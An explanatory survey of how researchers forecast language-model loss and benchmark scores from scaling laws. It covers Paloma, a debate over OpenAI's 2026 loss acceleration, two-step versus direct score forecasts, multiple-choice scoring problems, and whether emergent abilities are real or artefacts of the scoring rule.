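This conversion doesn't help when the test texts differ. Researchers usually measured loss on one body of text and assumed that the result carried over to others, so Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built Paloma, a test covering 546 kinds of English text and code, including posts from individual Reddit communities. Adding more code to the training data may lower a model's loss on code but leave its loss on medical text unchanged. A forecaster should therefore measure the small models on text that resembles the work the large one will do.

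The floor matters most for long-range forecasts. In the jet study, values of the floor, E, from 0 to about 0.2 fitted the data almost equally well, even with 136 points. The forecasts were still good because the larger models were far from any floor in that range. Closer to the floor, the predicted improvement would depend heavily on the value chosen for E. According to Mint, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, expects loss to appear to improve more slowly as models approach the floor, while each small gain brings a larger improvement in ability. If so, a flattening loss curve would be poor evidence that models had stopped improving.

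### The break in OpenAI's losses

Pachocki's November 2026 proposal for common limits came with the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times faster. With so few models, the ratio depends on how the trend is fitted, and METR's range is roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site.

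Extending the old line from February to November 2026 would have predicted a drop in loss of less than 0.02, but on the new line the loss fell by about 0.12.

A scaling law relates loss to compute or data, while OpenAI's chart relates it to dates, so this was not a failure of a scaling law. Even with unchanged training methods, the loss would fall faster over time if OpenAI started increasing its compute faster. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) wishes for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

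According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to AI automating the work, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. If investment is the main cause, the steep decline could end when the effects of that investment run out, but it could continue or speed up if automation becomes more important.

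OpenAI's choice of which models to train and release probably also matters. According to Kaplan's figures in IT之家, GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had a loss of 0.876, lower than that of the later o3. OpenAI could therefore reach a lower loss in 2025 than most of its releases that year suggest. The old trend may be so flat partly because the company was selling smaller models.

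Some critics doubt the measurement. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary when it released GPT-4o in 2024, and thezvi reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer cut the test text into 3% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.91 would become 0.94 with no change in the quality of the predictions. That would hide more than a year of progress at the old rate and make the period before 2026 look too flat, but it would not make 2026 look steeper. The software developer Simon Willison describes an experiment in which the token count was the same for seven OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6, so they probably share a tokenizer. If they do, a change of tokenizer can't explain the differences in loss between them.

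The philosopher Toby Ord worries more generally that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. OpenAI admits that its held-out set is small, though thezvi doubts that this explains the break. All the models are tested on the same text, so much of the random error should cancel out in comparisons between them. A more serious problem would arise if newer models had trained on more code similar to OpenAI's own, because their loss on this test would then fall faster than their loss on other text. Publishing losses on several kinds of text would show whether that had happened.

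Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, and METR finds that this loss also seems to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, part of the difference may be because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A faster decline at both companies, which use different test texts, makes an error specific to OpenAI's chart less likely.

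However, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor a similar index of METR's shows a break at the same time. Three METR researchers hypothesize that this is because models also differ in how well they use a longer written answer. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. OpenAI may have relied more on it before 2026 and more on pretraining since. If so, the flat losses before 2026 and the steep decline since could both be real, even though the scores rose steadily throughout.

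## Turning a predicted loss into a predicted test score

A developer who can forecast a planned model's loss to within one percent still doesn't know how many exam questions the model will answer correctly, or how many working programs it will write. Researchers have forecast such scores to within about two percentage points, but mainly on well-known benchmarks, with a fixed training recipe, and from small models that already scored better than random guessing. When the small models scored close to random guessing, forecasts have missed by more than ten points. On many benchmarks, scores follow no trend that researchers could extrapolate.

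### Two routes from compute to score

Many forecasters go in two steps. They predict the loss from the compute, then convert the loss into a score with a second curve, which they fit to models whose loss and score they have both measured. This second curve is usually S-shaped, because scores stay at the guessing level while the loss is high, then climb, then level off near the maximum:

$$\text{accuracy} = g + \frac{1-g}{1+e^{-k(L_0-L)}}$$

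Here g is the score from guessing, L₀ is the loss at which a model scores halfway between guessing and perfect, and k is how steeply the score rises as the loss falls. L may be the general pretraining loss, but many forecasters use the loss on the benchmark's correct answers, since it is more closely related to the task and also falls smoothly as compute grows.

Suppose the planned model in the earlier invented example takes a four-option multiple-choice test, and that g is 0.25, L₀ is 2.2 and k is 20.

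| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.73 | 25% |
| 10²² | 2.52 | 25% |
| 10²³ | 2.35 | 28% |
| 10²⁴ | 2.22 | 56% |
| 10²⁵ | 2.11 | 89% |

The score barely changes between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, where the loss falls by 0.21, but doubles between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, where the loss falls by only 0.13.

In the steep middle of the curve, a small error in the predicted loss causes a large error in the predicted score. If the loss forecast for 10²⁴ FLOP is one percent too high, the predicted score is about 48%, and if it is one percent too low, about 64%. The forecaster who rounded the small models' losses to two decimal places, and therefore predicted a loss of 2.18 instead of 2.22, would predict a score just over 70%. At 10²⁵ FLOP, where the curve is flatter, a one percent error in either direction keeps the predicted score between 85% and 93%.

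The forecaster also has to estimate L₀ and k, and scores from small models may not be enough to do so. In the example, every model up to 10²² FLOP scores about 25%. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of such a score is about 1.4 points, which is too large to detect the largest model's 0.1-point advantage over guessing. Adding a run at 10²³ FLOP would still not determine L₀ and k. Curves with a steepness of 15 and of 30 can both pass through 25% at 10²² FLOP and 28% at 10²³ if L₀ is adjusted, but they predict 45% and 80% at 10²⁴.

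One way around this is to take the second curve from models that other people have trained. Marin, an open project that publishes its models and training records, did this for its Delphi series. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, accuracy stays near chance for models trained with less than about 10²¹ FLOP, although the probabilities they give the right answers already improve smoothly. The team fits its scaling law to those probabilities, then converts them into scores with an S-shaped curve fitted to outside models. This works only if Marin's models and the outside ones get similar scores when they give the right answers similar probabilities.

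The other route skips the loss and relates the score directly to compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, propose the formula

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}, \qquad Q = \frac{\text{accuracy}-g}{1-g}$$

where Q is the accuracy after correcting for guessing, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Suppose that guessing never works on some benchmark, and that a developer's models score 10% at 10²¹ FLOP and 25% at 10²². The values of −ln Q are 2.30 and 1.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q by 0.60. Two more such steps give 0.83 and 0.50, which correspond to scores of 43% at 10²³ FLOP and just over 60% at 10²⁴.

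This method requires fitting only one curve, but it needs models that already score above chance. Krajewski and colleagues use only runs that score at least five points above chance, because lower scores vary too much from run to run. In the invented multiple-choice example, that rule would exclude even the run at 10²³ FLOP, leaving no runs from which to predict the score at 10²⁴.

### How well the forecasts have done

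OpenAI used the direct route to forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems in which a program tests each answer. It fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate, using models trained with about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very close on the third-easiest group, for which OpenAI published a chart. OpenAI reported that its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except on the easiest problems, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. It gave no average error.

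This was an impressive distance to extrapolate, but the method requires small models to solve a problem at least occasionally, since the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. The forecast therefore has to leave out the hardest problems, which are the most informative about the limit of a model's capability. Krajewski and colleagues add that OpenAI saw the pass rate on some individual problems fall as models grew, even though the average trend was smooth.

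In 2024, Meta forecast Llama 3's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. It first predicted the loss on the correct answers from compute, then converted that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. The small training runs behind the forecast used at most 10²² FLOP, while the largest Llama 3 model used 3.8 × 10²⁵, about 3,800 times as much. The forecast was only slightly too low.

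Meta's task was easier than the size of the extrapolation suggests. Meta fitted the second curve partly to its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which had used about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so that step extrapolated compute by a factor of only about 45. The largest Llama 3 model also scored well above 90%, on the flat upper part of the curve, where an error in the predicted loss changes the predicted score very little.

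Akshita Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tried more benchmarks in the same year. They trained a "model ladder", a series of small models that together used about 1% of the compute of the two they wanted to predict, OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, their two-step forecasts were within 2 points of the actual scores for both models. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points, often because those scores fluctuated more.

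Krajewski and colleagues at Apple made the most systematic comparison of the two routes. They did 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens from a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. For the main test, they fitted the direct formula to runs that used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest of those runs.

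The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points. It ranged from half a point on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren. On LBPP, a programming benchmark, the forecast was off by 1.5 points, but this was a relative error of 13% because the models' scores were so low. For a rare but dangerous ability, the relative error may matter more than the error in points, because a success rate of 2% instead of 1% halves the number of attempts an attacker needs.

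Krajewski and colleagues compared the routes and found an average relative error of 1.96% for the direct formula and 6.35% for two steps with an S-shaped curve. In points, the errors were 1.5 and 4.7. However, the direct formula's relative errors on individual benchmarks average 4.72%, and the main text does not explain the difference. They attribute the two-step route's larger error to the second curve magnifying any error from the first. On ARC Challenge, the two-step curve fitted the smaller runs better than one of the direct formulas did, but its forecast was worse.

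Bhagia and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that two steps work better. The difference in how far they extrapolated may explain part of the disagreement. Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated less than sevenfold in compute, from models that were already well above chance, the best possible conditions for a direct formula. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a successful two-step forecast over a similar distance. A model trained with eight times the largest fitted compute matched the predicted curves for both the loss on correct answers and a combined benchmark score.

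The direct route does much worse when the small models score near zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Marin's Delphi series with GSM8K, the benchmark that had given Krajewski and colleagues the most trouble. Delphi's largest model, trained with 10²³ FLOP, scored 25.9%. A standard S-shaped curve relating score to compute predicted a score 12 points too low, even though the fit included models trained with a tenth as much compute. All the models below 10²² FLOP had scored between 0.5% and 2%, so the fit had very little data on how scores rise with compute. Van Adrichem and colleagues then developed a method for predicting abilities that small models do not show.

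Going by the paper's error figures, Krajewski and colleagues' larger models scored roughly 58% on the same benchmark with less than half of that compute. A tenth of their training text was worked mathematics, which is probably why their scores began to improve with much less compute. When they trained instead on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, scores on mathematics and code stayed at chance, while scores on general questions still followed the formula. The constants for a score, like those for loss, therefore hold only for one data mixture.

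Marin's two-step forecasts cover GSM8K, HumanEval and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Marin reports that it predicted the loss of the largest Delphi model to within 0.2% from runs with 300 times less compute, but it doesn't report the error in its predicted scores. In the invented example, an error of 0.2% in the loss at 10²⁴ FLOP would change the predicted score by only about 1.6 points. If loss forecasts are usually that accurate, most of the error in a two-step forecast must come from converting the loss into a score.

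### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

The loss depends only on the probability that a model gives to the right text. A multiple-choice score also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed how that dependence makes the score hard to predict from compute.

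Evaluators commonly run a multiple-choice test on a base model by computing the probability of each listed answer as a continuation of the question. These probabilities are usually small because the model could continue in many other ways. The evaluator ignores all other continuations, rescales the listed answers' probabilities to add up to 1, and counts the question as correct if the right answer has the largest share. The table shows invented probabilities for two models on one question.

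| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Probability of a tempting wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Probability of the second wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Probability of the third wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Loss on the correct answer | 3.91 | 2.30 |
| Correct answer's share of the four | 40% | 40% |
| Result | right | wrong |

The larger model assigns the correct answer five times as much probability as the smaller model does, so its loss on that answer is much lower. But it also assigns more probability to one of the wrong answers, so the correct answer's share of the probability among the answer choices stays the same and the model gets the question wrong.

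Schaeffer and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice using five families of language models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the models' results rose with training compute after each stage of the calculation. With the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, about 90% of the questions on ARC Challenge had a correlation with compute above 0.75. Converting the logarithm back into a probability did not affect the rank correlation, because the models stayed in the same order. After the rescaling, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. Marking the model right or wrong according to the answer with the largest share lowered the figure further. The same pattern held for most of the other benchmarks and model families.

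Schaeffer and colleagues found that replacing accuracy with a smoother measure, the Brier score, did not restore the lost correlation. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's shares and the ideal ones (1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest), so it changes gradually where accuracy jumps. But it is calculated from shares that already depend on the wrong answers.

These effects need not cancel out over a whole benchmark the way random errors do in an average. Suppose a model gives every correct answer a probability of 0.4 and divides the other 0.6 among the three wrong ones. If it spreads the 0.6 evenly, each wrong answer gets 0.2 and the model scores 100%. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong answer each time, it scores 0%. The loss on the correct answers is the same in both cases.

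But Krajewski and colleagues found that averages such as the loss and the Brier score were closely related to accuracy within their own series of models, where an S-shaped curve explained more than 95% of the variation. The two findings are compatible. Models that share a recipe and training data likely assign probability to the wrong answers in similar ways, so a curve fitted to some of them describes the others well. The curve may stop working when the recipe changes or when the target model is much larger than the fitted ones, and the forecaster could not detect this from the loss.

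A more thorough solution would be to also forecast the probability of each wrong answer to each question. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as models grow, so there may be a trend to fit. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probabilities of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. A forecaster would also have to fit a separate curve for each wrong answer, which means thousands of curves for a single benchmark.

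### How many benchmarks follow a trend

Papers that propose a scaling law usually illustrate it with benchmarks on which it works. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, instead went through all 46 tasks in a published set of results and asked how many had a regular relationship between loss and score. They looked for a close fit to

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

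where x is the loss on a validation text, y is the result on the task, and a, b and c are constants. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly in this way.

Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 tasks into five groups. In the first, scores got worse as the loss fell, which researchers call inverse scaling. In the second, scores changed direction as the loss fell. In the third, scores improved, but with so much noise that the shape of the curve was unclear. The fourth group showed no trend. In the fifth, which they call breakthrough scaling, scores stayed flat and then rose suddenly. The test in the invented example belongs to this last group.

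The 39% figure is not the probability that a given forecast will be right, because the tasks were not a random sample of what people want models to do and the models were small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters. A task on which all of them were guessing would show no trend even if larger models improved on it steadily. The standard was also strict in one respect, since a two-step forecaster could fit an S-shaped curve to a breakthrough task, although this would help only once some models' scores had begun to rise.

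Choosing the validation text was another problem. Developers comparing models trained on different data need to measure the loss on the same text, and there is no obvious right choice. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection. They measured the loss on C4 and on code in 100 programming languages from Paloma, the test collection described earlier, then plotted each loss against the score on CoQA, a benchmark of conversational questions about a passage of text.

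At a given loss on C4, the RedPajama models scored higher on CoQA than the C4 models, but at a given loss on code they scored lower. Both plots used the same models and the same CoQA scores. The ranking probably reversed because RedPajama contains a good deal of code, so a model trained on it reaches a low loss on code without being especially good at answering questions. A model trained on web pages has to be more capable in general to reach the same loss on code. On HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the most plausible continuation of a short description, the two training collections looked equally good with one validation text and quite different with the other.

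Small changes to a test can have similar effects. Lourie and colleagues found ten tasks that also appeared in DataDecide, a later project with its own models, and three of them followed a different trend there. Scores on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, went up and down in the first set of results but followed a clean curve in DataDecide, where the questions had more answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first set but not in DataDecide, probably because DataDecide's models covered a narrower range of losses.

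That last case suggests that some irregular results come from poor experiments rather than from the tasks themselves. Lourie and colleagues accept this possibility and describe downstream forecasts as unreliable under current practice, not in principle. Evidence from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to another, so the forecaster should show that the formula predicts held-out models on the benchmark in question, with the same data, validation text and answer format as the planned model.

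### Predictors that use more than the loss

Several groups have tried to improve on these curves by giving the predictor more information. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), who include all three critics, argue that an average loss hides useful detail, because two models with the same average can predict different words badly. They also argue that tasks scale in too many different ways for a single formula to fit them all. They therefore trained a small neural network to make the forecast.

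The network predicts a model's benchmark scores at a later point in training, with a range of uncertainty, from the model's earlier scores and the probabilities the model gives to each of 256,000 pieces of text. Hu and colleagues trained the network on the records of 144 training runs, which covered six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 collections of training text, with scores on 66 tasks.

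On new runs, the network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. The ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%. The network correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the curves. It also predicted scores on tasks that Hu and colleagues had kept out of its training, which a separately fitted curve for each task cannot do.

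Hu and colleagues tested the network on models much larger than those in its training records. The largest was a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, 12 times the size of any in those records. They also tested it on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo hybrid, which is not a pure transformer. The network still had the lowest error of the methods they compared. But in every test it was given the benchmark scores from the first 20% of the run it was predicting, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue an expensive run, but it can't forecast a model's scores before training begins.

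This also complicates the comparison with the curves. Hu and colleagues gave the curves the true loss at the later point, which no real forecaster would know, but not the run's early scores. A version of the network that received only those scores achieved about 90% of the improvement. Most of the gain therefore came from the early scores, which are not available before training.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, replace the general loss with measurements on worked solutions to the benchmark's problems, written by a human expert or a stronger model. They run each solution through the model they are assessing and record how well it predicts the next token, for instance how often the solution's actual next token is among the model's five most likely predictions. They can give extra weight to rare tokens or to places where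 the model is uncertain. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict many of the right steps, so these measurements can improve long before the score does.

Patel and colleagues combined ten such measurements with eight weightings to get 80 candidates, which they call proxy metrics. For each benchmark, they chose the metric that extrapolated best within the early part of a run. They then used the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B to predict its scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into the run. The typical error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute.

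The proxy metrics gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, they were 6.9 points off, while the compute curve was almost exactly right. All these forecasts concerned a single model at different stages of its training, so they don't test whether a small model's proxy metrics would predict a large model's score, which Patel and colleagues list as an open question.

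They did test the metrics across model sizes on an easier problem, choosing training data. DataDecide includes models trained on 25 collections of text, in sizes from 4 million parameters upwards. Proxy metrics from the smallest models correctly picked the better of two collections more than 85% of the time, judged by the scores of billion-parameter models. This took about a hundred-thousandth of the larger models' compute. Ranking the collections by small models' benchmark scores took about 10,000 times more compute to reach the same accuracy. Developers can therefore use tiny models to choose training data, even if they can't use them to predict the final model's score.

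### Forecasting open-ended answers

Most work does not resemble a multiple-choice test. When a model writes a program or solves a mathematics problem, there is no list of wrong answers to divide the probability among, so the difficulty that Schaeffer and colleagues described does not arise. The evaluator can also let the model try several times and measure pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With enough attempts, even a weak model gets a measurable score.

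Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, fitted pass-at-k with

$$-\ln(\text{pass-at-}k) = E_k + \frac{A_k}{C^{\alpha_k}}$$

where the floor E, the size A and the exponent α all depend on the number of attempts. On GSM8K the floor disappeared at about a hundred attempts. The exponent rose from 0.12 with one attempt to 0.38 with ten thousand, so extra compute in training raised the score faster when the model could try more often.

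In a backtest, the formula was fitted to models trained with less compute and used to predict the result of the one trained with the most, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model (about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP). Forecasts for one attempt and for a hundred were reliable if the fit included models trained with at least a hundredth of that model's compute. For ten thousand attempts, the fit needed models with about a thirtieth. When all the models in the fit were below these thresholds, the error grew and the fitted constants became unstable.

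Even within that range, the forecast error levelled off at about 10% of −ln(pass-at-k), both for one attempt (k = 1) and for a hundred (k = 100). If the true pass rate were 10%, an error of that size would give a forecast of about 8% or 13%.

A second version of the formula replaces compute with the probability that a model assigns to a correct reference solution. Its forecasts were about as accurate as those based on compute. Its constants stabilized with models that used up to 100,000 times less compute than the target, which might allow forecasts much further ahead, but the forecasts relied on the target model's own probability for the reference solutions. A developer would have to predict that probability before training, which brings back the two-step method and its compounding errors.

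Krajewski and colleagues used one formula to predict scores on HumanEval and LBPP from both training compute and the number of attempts. On HumanEval, they fitted it to runs below 6 × 10²¹ FLOP with up to 32 attempts, and its average error on the held-out results was 2.8 points, or 8% of the score. Here too, the largest held-out run used less than seven times as much compute as the largest run in the fit.

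The Pythia backtest went further, but it covered only one family of base models and 128 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks. If its hundredfold limit held for today's models, a developer planning a 10²⁶ FLOP run would first have to train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, using the same recipe, to get a reliable forecast.

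## Forecasting abilities that small models do not show

For some abilities, forecasters have no trend to extrapolate, because every small model fails completely or does no better than guessing, and then a larger model succeeds. Researchers disagree about whether these jumps are real or come from how people score tests. They have also found ways to detect faint signs of an ability in models that seem to lack it. The best of these methods forecast a model's score on school mathematics to within three percentage points, though the model was trained with a thousand times more compute than any used to fit the forecast. But all of these methods require the forecaster to know which ability to look for.

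### The evidence for sudden jumps

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a chart of scores against training compute, the scores stay near the level of random guessing up to some scale and then rise well above it. By this definition, nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

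They drew their evidence from published results, plotting eight tasks across five families of language models. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models did so until it reached 10²³. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less scored no better than chance, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ scored much higher. Berti and colleagues cite an even sharper increase from another study, in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit addition problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

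Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in prompting and fine-tuning techniques. Asking for intermediate steps helped only models trained with more than about 10²³ FLOP. Instruction tuning hurt the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and improved it for models with around 100 billion. Other researchers soon got instruction tuning to work on smaller models with a different architecture, so these thresholds are not fixed. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and expect better training data to lower them.

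One of their cases shows how a run of failures can mislead experts. The largest GPT-3 model scored at chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, when given a single example. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

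### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that most of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. For example, a model might have the same probability of getting each step of a ten-step task right, but its answer counts only if all ten are right.

| Success rate per step | All ten steps right | Average number of right steps |
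|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 7 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 9 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 9.5 |

The last column rises steadily. The middle column stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though the model does not change suddenly. A small test exaggerates this contrast, because a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

The general version starts from the loss per token, ℓ(N), which falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. If an answer has k tokens and errors are independent,

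$$p = e^{-\ell(N)}, \qquad \text{accuracy} \approx p^{k} = e^{-k\,\ell(N)}$$

where p is the probability of getting one token right. Errors are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula reproduced the shape of the published curves.

They then tested the idea on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The models showed the familiar jump on longer answers when only a fully correct answer counted. The same outputs improved smoothly with model size when they were scored by how many tokens someone would have to change to correct the answer. When the researchers generated many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on the original all-or-nothing measure.

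Schaeffer and colleagues also reviewed the emergent abilities that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92% of the cases appeared under two scoring rules, exact match with the target text and multiple-choice accuracy. For LaMDA, whose outputs were public, switching from multiple-choice accuracy to the smoother Brier score removed the jumps. They could also make image models appear to have new emergent abilities by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

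Berti and colleagues think this proves less than it seems to. If a model answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, only one digit differs from the right answer, 9724, but the model is off by 7,000. A score that gives this answer nearly full credit may measure something other than skill at arithmetic. They add that the charts of the larger test sets use a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gradual. They also point to tasks such as modular arithmetic and French–English translation, where scores jumped even under rules that give partial credit.

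Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation themselves. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell with scale even among models whose scores were flat. But they could not use that loss to predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

### Thresholds that remain under smooth scoring

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) related abilities to pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they had trained on.

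On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and GSM8K word problems in English and Chinese), scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. The 2.2 threshold applies only to Du's text and tokenizer, so it can't be compared with the losses below 1 that OpenAI reports.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with two smooth measures, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. Both showed a turn at about the same loss. The Brier score had also been improving before the turn, but the models may not have been learning the material, because a model can improve its Brier score just by spreading its probability more evenly across the options. On a four-option question, a model that puts all its probability on a random option has an average Brier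 score of 1.5, and one that gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75.

These results do not rule out a hidden trend. Unlike the Brier score, the raw probability of the right answer does not depend on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options. It can already be rising while accuracy is at chance, as it was in Marin's small models.

Experiments that Berti and colleagues describe give stronger evidence that some jumps are real. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. Until the biographies made up a critical share of the text, the models memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share they began to learn them, and the transition was visible in the loss, so no scoring rule could have created it.

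Sun and Wang, whose work the same survey covers, however, analysed thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But the models came from many developers, and averaging over different training recipes would smooth out a jump that happens at a different model size for each recipe.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a strict scoring rule can turn smooth improvement into a jump in scores, and that this explains at least GPT-3's arithmetic results, but they did not show that it explains every case. Du and colleagues showed that a smoother score does not always reveal a trend, though some other measurement might.

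Both arguments are weak for forecasting because they concern curves drawn after the larger models existed. To use the ten-step table in advance, a forecaster must already have picked the task, divided it into steps and measured the success rate per step. Someone who had never thought of testing a model on that task would have had nothing to plot, however smooth the hidden trend was. Du's threshold has a similar problem, since nobody could know that 2.2 was the relevant loss until a model had passed it.

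### Counting very rare successes

If the ability is known and a program can check the answers, the simplest way to find an early signal is to let small models try many more times. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had models answer each problem until they got it right once or twice, with a cap of about 100,000 tries. If the r-th success comes on try K, the estimated success rate is r/K. For example, a second success on the 5,000th try gives an estimate of 0.04%, which would almost certainly show up as zero on an ordinary test.

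This estimate is biased upward when r is small. With r = 2 and a very low true rate, it averages about twice the true rate. An evaluator can avoid the bias by using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead.

To extrapolate, Hu and colleagues assume that the loss on every token of the answer falls as the same power of model size. The success rate P then follows

$$P = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \ln(-\ln P) = \ln c - \alpha \ln N$$

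so ln(−ln P) plotted against ln N is a straight line. This is the direct formula from the previous section with model size in place of compute. The difference is that the extra tries supply data points where an ordinary test gives only zeros.

They trained one series of models on code and another on a mixture of code and other text. They fitted the line to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to forecast the performance of a model with 2.4 billion, trying both a single curve for each benchmark and a separate curve for each problem.

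| Benchmark and series | Measured success rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding, mixed series | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed series | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline error of 0.05% is the relative error in the first row. In the other rows, the same method is off by 2.9%, 1.7% and 19%. The single curve did better on Emoji Movie, a test of naming films from emoji that researchers often cite as an example of an emergent ability. Even so, a standard test is far too coarse to forecast a success rate of a quarter of one percent to within a fifth of its value.

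The method was used to forecast only slightly beyond the models in the fit. The target model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest of them and, because the amount of training text grew with model size, about 2.6 times the compute. Including smaller models, which succeed less often, would take many more tries. At a success rate of one in 100,000, a model needs an average of 100,000 tries per problem to succeed once. The method also fails on multiple-choice tests, where random guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time.

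Some abilities also grow faster than a line through the small models would forecast. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks that require a model to learn an unusual rule from a few examples in its prompt. On five of them, success rose faster and faster as models grew. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded within the cap.

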